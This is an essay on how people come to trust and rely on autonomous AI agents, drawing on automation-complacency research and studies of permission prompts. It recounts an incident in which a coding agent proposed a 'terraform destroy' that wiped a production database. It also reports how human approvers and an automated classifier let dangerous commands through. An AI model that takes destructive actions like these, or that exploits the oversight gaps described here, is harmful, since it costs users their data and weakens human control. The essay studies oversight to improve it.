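# Human reliance on autonomous AI systems: how to measure whether trust is settling, fluctuating or misplaced

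## Trust, reliance and levels of autonomy

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites and calling other software. An overseer decides how much of this an agent may do unchecked, and checks, approves or stops its work. The overseer may be a trained operator or just a developer. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked whether people make this decision well. Their early cases were autopilots, ship navigation and plant controllers. Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to AI agents, though it doesn't fit perfectly.

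In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. By default, Claude Code at the time asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Grigorev says in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he was running the agent in a mode that skips these prompts.

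Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing what already exists. That file was still on his old laptop, so on the new one Terraform began to build everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the state file. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to finish the job, and he let it. The command deleted the live course platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon had a hidden copy and restored the data a day later. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That was part of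 the cause, but Grigorev concluded that he had relied too much on the agent. He stopped letting it run Terraform commands and decided to review every plan and run the commands himself.

Control went from approval of each command, which is the product's starting point, to free running to fully manual. The events of that night don't show whether Grigorev's trust is settling, because a single drop after a scare looks the same whether he stays at manual for a year or hands the permissions back in three weeks and revokes them after the next surprise. Telling the two apart would require a dated log of what he let the agent do, on which tasks, what he checked, and how often the agent was right. In the interview, he lists deletion protection, independent backups and a separate Terraform project, but does not mention whether he still runs every command himself, so it is unclear how much control he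 had kept by then.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Even a perfect log would record only what Grigorev did, not what he thought of the agent. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which means acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they describe how beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what they do.

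Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust, so their reliance can change while their trust does not. Grigorev removed all of the agent's Terraform permissions, yet he told Rootly that he did not blame it and that "I don't want to go back to the old way." This is one man's recollection, but it is hard to read as a collapse of trust. A change of default settings can also increase reliance without increasing trust. From 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans start in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. A developer who has never chosen a setting now lets the agent do more, though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

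Trust can also change while reliance stays the same. Anthropic's documentation says an administrator can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation. A developer there could trust the agent more every month and still answer the same prompts. Lee and See give simpler examples from older machinery, such as operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. They also list workload and operators' confidence in their own skill among the factors that change reliance independently of trust. The last factor fits Grigorev fairly well, since he teaches Terraform and named overconfidence in his Terraform skills as his remaining problem.

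An experiment that Lee and See cite suggests how widely trust and reliance can diverge. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on complacency towards automation and then watched them supervise an automated system of constant reliability. The people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of the system's failures, while the less complacent caught only 18.7%, the opposite of what their scores would lead one to expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that this is because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

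### How trust and reliance go wrong

Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability on the task warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is the opposite error. Some paper mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

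Automation complacency is a fault of behaviour in which the overseer checks a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention to permission requests as more of them arrive. However, Anthropic was making the case for its new default, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the difference between 17% and 5% compares different people at different points in a session. Still, the setup would have to be very artificial to explain a refusal rate as low as 13.6%. Overseers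 can also be complacent without overtrusting the system, since someone with a low opinion of an agent may stop reading its requests simply because there are so many.

Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence at hand justifies. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes users deferring to a system's output "even when contradictory evidence is available". This differs from complacency, in which the overseer does not look at the evidence. Grigorev's consent to "terraform destroy" is a fair but debatable example of automation bias. He knew that the new site shared a Terraform setup with his live platform, and he had just pointed the agent to the file describing that platform, yet the proposal "looked logical" to him. The example is debatable because he had not seen the agent unpack the file, and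 without that detail the proposal was reasonable.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Appropriate trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See split this match into parts, one of which is calibration, the overall correspondence between trust and capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

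Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task is 60% with one model, 75% with the next and 95% with a third, and a developer expects 76%, 77% and 78%. Her expectations are almost exactly right on average, but her resolution is very poor, because they rise by only two points while the success rate rises by 35. A developer who expects 40%, 55% and 75% has bad calibration, because he is 20 points too low each time, but excellent resolution, because his expectations rise as much as the success rate does.

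Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts particular functions of a system to different degrees. For example, an agent might succeed at 98% of unit tests, 90% of code clean-ups and 64% of infrastructure changes. A developer who gives it equal numbers of each and expects 84% success on every type is right on average, but she overtrusts it by 20 points on infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. Grigorev's response was specific in this sense. He withdrew the agent's permissions for Terraform, while the same issue of alexeyondata describes Claude Code helping him update a programming workshop.

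Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a change of situation. Grigorev's trust lacked this specificity. Running Terraform on that platform felt natural to him because it had gone well so many times, but the state file had always been in place. On the new laptop, the same commands were far more dangerous, but his trust did not change. Even a list of about a hundred resources to create, when he expected five or six, lowered it only temporarily.

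Low resolution makes it hard to measure whether trust is settling, because a person whose trust responds to nothing produces the same flat line as a person whose trust has converged on the right value. Some people's trust does seem to be unresponsive, as Lee and See cite several studies in which trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some participants and hardly changed for others.

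They also argue that trust can rest on performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it), and that it tends to be robust when it rests on several of these and fragile when it rests on only one. If that carries over to AI agents, overseers who know nothing about an agent except its run of good results should show the largest changes in trust after a failure.

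### Autonomy as a design decision

Lee and See treat automation as either engaged or not, though they concede that real reliance is often more graded. This simplification doesn't suit AI agents, because most of the interesting choices lie between the extremes. An autonomy level is a step on an ordered scale of what an agent may do without human approval. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the classic ten-step scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer acts once the person approves, and one step higher it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it decides and acts with no regard to the person.

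Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels for current agents and name each after the user's role. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same across the levels and vary only that role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Control the user keeps |
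|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent offers search queries, summaries and code | Full control; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan; the user keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user about directions and sources | Can comment, pause and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
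| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, an access key or a yes to the report's format | Approves or rejects at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and their central claim is that this is a decision separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on small, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has a narrow range and high autonomy.

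Separating an agent's level of autonomy from its capability seems right as a point about design, and it stops readers from taking the level as proof of quality. The separation is harder to maintain in measurement, and Feng and colleagues' own proposal doesn't maintain it. They would run an agent on test tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until its success rate passes a threshold, and assign the level from the involvement it needed. A weaker model needs more help and so gets a lower level, even if its developers designed it to run alone. This procedure finds the highest level at which the agent performs well enough, which is useful to know but is a fact about capability.

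Claude Code's permission modes form a working scale of autonomy. In Manual mode, the agent stops for review before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit project files freely. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, and the bypass mode drops nearly all checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can switch modes mid-session with a keystroke, so software could log each switch.

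The displayed autonomy mode may still overstate how closely a user is supervising the system. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by the approver, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But a user who approves everything without reading it is in effect an observer, even if the settings still list her as an approver.

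### What a measure has to answer

Measuring an overseer's trust involves checking whether the autonomy level changes, whether it settles, and whether the settled level is right, and each check needs different data. The first requires counting promotions and demotions, which move an agent to a higher or lower autonomy level. Grigorev's account contains one clear demotion, on one kind of task. The second requires the dates of many such moves, over a period long enough for the agent to have had both good and bad days. The third requires comparing the settled level with the warranted level, the highest autonomy level that the agent's current reliability and the stakes justify. Someone has to test the agent to determine the warranted level, because it can't be inferred from the overseer's choices, however long the log.

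## Why people check reliable automation less

An overseer's choices reveal little about an agent's reliability, partly because she checks its work less closely after a run of good results. In the classic experiments on this effect, people using a simulated cockpit did some of the work by hand and supervised a computer that did the rest.

### The flight-simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, who worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes more fully what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

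Each person used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. If the computer detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the simulation reset the gauge.

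In the constant-reliability group, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block. That number was 14 of 16 (87.5%) for half the group and nine of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, the computer switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on the manual tasks, but also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

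In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught, but in each of the next 11 the variable-reliability group caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. As a rough guide to how low, even the better monitors in the questionnaire study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman caught only about half of a steady system's failures. People who monitored the gauges entirely by hand caught over 70%, according to a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

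For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned off the computer's monitoring, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions per block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still performed worse than the other group. It was therefore slower to recover even from a total failure, when human oversight matters most.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several mundane explanations. The groups had detected malfunctions about equally well during manual practice, and their reaction times did not differ. The variable-reliability group also did the joystick and fuel tasks just as well, so its advantage did not come from neglecting them.

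In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People detected the computer's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable. If the first experiment used 24 of the 40 participants, only 16 remained for this one, too few to rule out a small effect of variable reliability. But detection differed enough between the two experiments to suggest that people miss failures mainly when they have something else to do.

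### Steadiness and level

In the first experiment, people in the constant-reliability group whose computer missed two malfunctions per block monitored no worse than those whose computer missed seven, so the experiment doesn't quite show that people neglect a system because it is good. The number of failures also can't explain the gap between the constant- and variable-reliability groups, because both averaged 4.5 misses per block. In the variable-reliability group, the computer missed two malfunctions in one block and seven in the next.

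Detection depended on whether the computer's performance changed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and strengthens each time they encounter it in the same way. On this account, people with a steady computer formed an opinion of it early and stopped revising it, even when the computer was bad. People whose computer kept changing had a reason to keep checking. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment measured only detection, not mindset.

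The level of reliability probably matters too. The experiment had 24 people in four subgroups, so it could easily have missed the effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites another study in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who did the task manually. The level can also only influence people who have a chance to learn it. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), people classified shapes with automated suggestions. Reliability affected their performance less when aids of different reliability appeared in random order than when they appeared in separate blocks.

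The result about steadiness suggests that customers may check an AI agent less partly because it performs the same way every day, which is also what they want from it.

### How attention moves away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review the research that followed in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and put attention at the centre of their explanation. According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey use the term "complacency" only when too little monitoring also harms performance.

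The effect starts with competition for attention. People have to keep attending to the manual task because the target they control with the joystick drifts as soon as they neglect it. Nothing prompts them to check the gauges, because the computer fixes most malfunctions and the "OK" light stays on even when it fails to fix one. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people tend to favour their manual tasks over the automated one. This is also why the effect disappears when monitoring is the only task.

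When automation is reliable, most checks find nothing wrong. Looking at the gauges then takes effort and reveals very little, while skipping a check usually does no harm and leaves more time for the joystick. Each uneventful lapse makes the next one easier. In the simulation, even a lapse that coincided with a failure had no visible penalty, because the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds.

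People who check automation less also notice fewer of its failures, so it seems more reliable than it is and they see less reason to check. Suppose someone sees every red light but notices only a quarter of the computer's misses. With the better computer, she sees 14 successes and, on average, half a failure per block, so it seems about 97% reliable when it is 87.5% reliable. With the worse computer, she sees nine successes and fewer than two failures, so it seems 84% reliable when it is 56% reliable.

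Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review fit this account. People who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But complacency persisted when researchers moved this display to the centre of the screen, so keeping it in view is apparently not enough. People can look at an instrument or a permission request without taking in what it shows. Something similar could explain why testers in Anthropic's test of permission prompts refused less often later in a session, though nobody tracked where they were looking.

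Outside the laboratory, the evidence is harder to interpret. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues cites an analysis of incidents in NASA's aviation database, where 77% of those with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. Analysts probably suspect over-reliance because somebody failed to notice something, so a large overlap is to be expected.

### When it is reasonable not to check

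Much of this decline in checking looks sensible, because an overseer with other work to do should look less often at a system that rarely fails. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to complacency research in 2000, arguing that missed failures do not prove complacency, since even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss what happens between checks. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher must state how often an ideal overseer would check and then show that the person checks less than that.

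Here is a small example of such a standard. Suppose a developer needs two minutes to check one action by a coding agent, and a check catches 80% of errors. A missed error takes her three hours to repair in a code clean-up and 40 hours in an infrastructure change. The expected time saved by a check is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the repair time if it is missed. She should check whenever this exceeds two minutes.

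| Action | Chance of an error | Cost if missed | Expected saving from a check | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up by an early version of the agent | 5% | 3 hours | 7.2 minutes | Yes |
| Clean-up by an improved version | 0.5% | 3 hours | 0.7 minutes | No |
| Infrastructure change by the improved version | 0.5% | 40 hours | 9.6 minutes | Yes |

The break-even point for checking clean-ups is an error rate of about 1.4%. Once the agent's error rate falls below that, a developer is right to stop checking clean-ups, even though she will miss every error in them. If she also stops checking infrastructure changes, she is complacent, although the agent is just as reliable there. An observer who knew only how often she checked could not tell the two cases apart.

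The example assumes that she knows the error rate and that it stays the same. In practice she has to estimate it, and if she never checks, she has no early sign that it has changed. This is a reason to check some clean-ups even when a single check takes more time than it saves on average. But very sparse checking is a weak safeguard. Suppose an update brings the error rate back to 5% while she checks one clean-up in 20. In every 500 clean-ups, she will catch on average one of the agent's 25 errors. She would presumably discover some of the others by their consequences and lose three hours to each.

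Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens the 1993 result. Nobody told the participants how much a missed malfunction mattered, a miss had no lasting effect, and the instructions told them to concentrate on other tasks, so ignoring the gauges might have been reasonable. However, the variable-reliability group had the same instructions and caught far more failures, without doing any worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. That suggests the others could have monitored better without giving up much. It isn't conclusive, since the extra monitoring may have taken effort that the scores didn't measure.

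*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind. Its optimal strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the model was fitted to older experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, which counts against the view that they have simply adapted well. The fixed optimal strategy also conflicts with the developer example, in which the ideal amount of checking falls as the agent improves. The ideal rate evidently depends on what the modeller chooses to penalise, so anyone who calls an overseer complacent should state those assumptions.

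### Experts, training and explanations

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. In the flight simulation, participants missed failures even after an explicit warning that the computer would miss some. Adding a second reviewer or an instruction in the manual may therefore not make an agent safer.

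A better explanation of the system's reasoning may not help either. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% of the time for others. Some saw only the aid's scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them. The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate, and it stopped people from rejecting the less reliable aid's good advice. It did not make people less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable aid. People have less reason to read an explanation when the aid is usually right, so the explanation is less likely to help them catch bad advice.

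This experiment also shows that competing tasks and missing feedback can't fully explain why people check reliable automation less. The participants had no joystick to distract them, and after each mission they learned whether the aid had been right, yet they still accepted bad advice from the aid with the better record. Checking takes effort even when there is nothing else to do, and that effort, combined with the limit of 60 seconds per mission, may be enough to make people skip it.

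### Predicting who will be complacent

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the complacency-potential rating scale in 1993 to identify people who are prone to complacency. It asks whether they agree, for example, that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, or that they would rather deposit money at a machine than with a human teller. As the previous section described, the people who scored as more complacent on such a questionnaire were the better monitors.

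According to Merritt and colleagues, a likely reason is that the scale mostly measures whether people trust automation, not how closely they monitor it. They also note that the original analysis of the scale's structure relied on only 139 people, and that some of the scale's items refer to video recorders and card catalogues.

The researchers wrote ten new questionnaire items about handling automation under a heavy workload and gave them to 475 online workers. The items formed two groups, one about using automation to lighten the load and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring items predicted how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.42). Those items also had no clear relation to the old scale. The correlation is moderate, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do at the end of a long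 shift. Still, the result suggests that a company choosing people to oversee its AI agents would learn more by asking candidates how they check automation than by asking whether they trust AI.

### Wandering minds

Complacency might also leave people free to think about other things. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) expected minds to wander more under a more reliable system. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. On one day it chose the wrong side 7% of the time, and on another, 40%. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking.

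Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. They were no more common with the good autopilot than with the bad one, even though the participants trusted the good one more and found it less demanding. Time on the task seems to have affected how often their minds wandered more than the autopilot's reliability did.

The result suggests that trust does not explain every lapse. An overseer who thinks poorly of an agent may still stop paying attention after watching it for 40 minutes. However, the study was small, and even its good autopilot made five mistakes in less than an hour, while the 2017 review describes aviation systems that fail once in ten million hours. Mind wandering could still increase when failures are that rare, but this experiment could not test that. Participants also had to click a button whenever the autopilot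 changed course, which may have kept their attention from falling further on the day they used the good autopilot.

### Rarer and harder interventions

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even when people notice a failure, they may be unable to deal with it. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, whose job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

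Bainbridge thought that people were badly suited to monitoring automation, since they cannot keep their attention for long on something that hardly ever changes. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without use and operators who have not been controlling a process do not have a current picture of its state. Yet they have to step in when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than routine operation. As the automation improves, it handles more of the ordinary cases, so the remaining ones become rarer and harder, and operators get less practice for them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, with the least need for manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

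The argument is mostly an analysis of how industrial work is organised, but later research supports parts of it. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues cites laboratory work in which people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. It also reports a loss of manual skills among people who work with automation.

A short break from manual control seems harmless. In a separate experiment in the Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do it for ten, and then take it back, four times over. Their performance after taking it back showed no lasting decline, even though they had noticed at most half of the small irregularities planted in the automated task. Bainbridge was concerned with skills that go unused for months or years, so this result doesn't contradict her.

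If short breaks do no harm, a system can regularly hand work back to people, which may improve their monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a similar flight simulation. People supervised an automated engine display over three 30-minute sessions, and all groups caught few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, some of them monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the computer resumed the task. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken the task back. Handing back the task also helped when the experimenters did it only for people who had been monitoring badly.

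The reason it worked is less clear. Ten minutes of manual work may remind people what a malfunction looks like, or it may simply break the routine in which they had stopped checking. How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain, because the whole experiment took an hour and a half. A developer could try the same with a coding agent by occasionally making an infrastructure change herself. A log of autonomy levels would show this as a demotion followed by a promotion, which would look the same as a loss and recovery of trust unless the log also recorded that she had planned it.

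## Experiments on people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent's mistakes are often harder to spot than those in the cockpit simulations, where anyone who looked at the right gauge in time could see that the computer had missed a malfunction. Code can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and a command can look routine to someone who doesn't know what it deletes. Several experiments from 2026 test whether people catch mistakes like these.

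### Wrong code that passes its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Some had done so on purpose, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realized only afterwards that they had done so, often because something had visibly gone wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

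The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, and the researchers fixed in advance what the agent would produce. In two tasks, its code was correct. In another two, the code passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

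One task was to work out what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance equal to the charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, while only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The 39% therefore reflects the researchers' choice of defects as well as the participants' vigilance. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but these were hard to ignore because nobody could move on until the checks passed.

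After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. This is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms, because confidence barely distinguished bad code from good and so would have been little help in deciding which functions to check again.

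More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17% and the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, but even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57%. The beginner and advanced groups were very small, however. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate to agents may not learn to check them better.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the fault

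Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the agent's work, measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running examples or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

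In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants showed behavioural oversight by doing something beyond the required checks. The researchers traced what happened in each task, and their counts show how the 43 misses came about.

| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
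| Tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only the six misses in the top row look like simple neglect. In the 23 below them, participants made an effort that was unlikely to reveal anything. Rerunning an example that already works makes participants more confident without telling them anything new. Asking the agent to review its own code has a similar weakness if they don't know what it tested. The four misses in the bottom row are debatable, because these participants saw that the code was wrong. In a company where an overseer can reject work or ask a colleague for help, these misses would count as successes.

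Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than those who gave themselves low ratings.

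Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Neither result should be used to predict misses, because participants who found a defect needed extra time to fix it, and they rated their thoroughness after they knew that their checking had paid off.

The researchers also recorded typing, mouse movements, gaze and heart rate. Most of these signals did not reliably separate the defects people fixed from those they missed, but inactivity was one that did. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on defects they fixed and 43% on defects they missed, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged overseers by how much they typed might therefore give its best ones lower ratings.

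### After a visible failure

The interviews suggested that a visible failure makes people pay attention again. The experiment tested whether the effect carried over to later tasks, and overall it did not. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of three tasks, and 40% of those that came after it.

This is a weak test, though. Everyone completed two rounds in the same order, so half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, after participants had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

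The timing of the silent defect seemed to matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A test that accounted for repeated tasks by the same person gave a p-value of 0.046, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise slightly less than once in 20 times if the spacing had no effect. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, a single good result can undo the caution that a failure produces, and an overseer's behaviour straight after an incident would be a poor guide to her behaviour one task later.

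The comparison is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups add up to 13 fixed defects out of 35, while the paper's overall figure of 40% implies 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

The explanation also doesn't account for participants falling far below the 39% they managed before the failure. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, they should have returned to about that level. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more careless than they were to begin with, but it seems more likely that the six people were unlucky or not very good at these tasks.

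Participants improved more between the rounds, when the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, a statistically significant increase after adjustment for the tasks. They went beyond the required checks about 91% of the time in both rounds, but in the second round more of their checks exposed the defect, and they recognised it more often when a check exposed it.

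Practice may explain part of this, but there was no comparison group without feedback to show how much. Still, the first-round results showed many participants that they had missed a mistake themselves, whereas a failed check shows only that the agent makes mistakes, which most of them presumably knew already. One participant reported expecting to do well on all three tasks, failing one, and then checking more thoroughly. Yet average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

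### One dangerous command

Anthropic's test of permission prompts, described earlier, involved far more people but measured much less about each of them. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the dangerous command did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Having a person like these testers review everything as well would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. A check that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%, so a buyer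 would also want to know how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic does not report that number.

With so many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger source of uncertainty is that testers may not behave like developers at work. They had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to be careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that practitioners adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of an action. If that is right, a test without consequences will make people look less careful than they are at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The first effect is probably stronger,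 but this can't be confirmed from the experiment.

The fall in refusals over a session, from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, is less certain than the average refusal rate. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group. Given the average, if no group refused more than 17% of the time, at most about 300 testers were in the group with 50 or more prompts, and the 5% is based on at most about 15 refusals. Testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. To rule this out, a researcher would have to randomize the position of the dangerous prompt and compare only people whose sessions were long enough to reach the later positions.

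Besides fatigue, people may approve a bad command because they can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information. Some of Anthropic's testers may not have understood what they were approving. That could explain a refusal rate that is low throughout a session, but not why the rate falls as the session goes on.

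Many people also seem not to read the prompts at all. In a screening questionnaire for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

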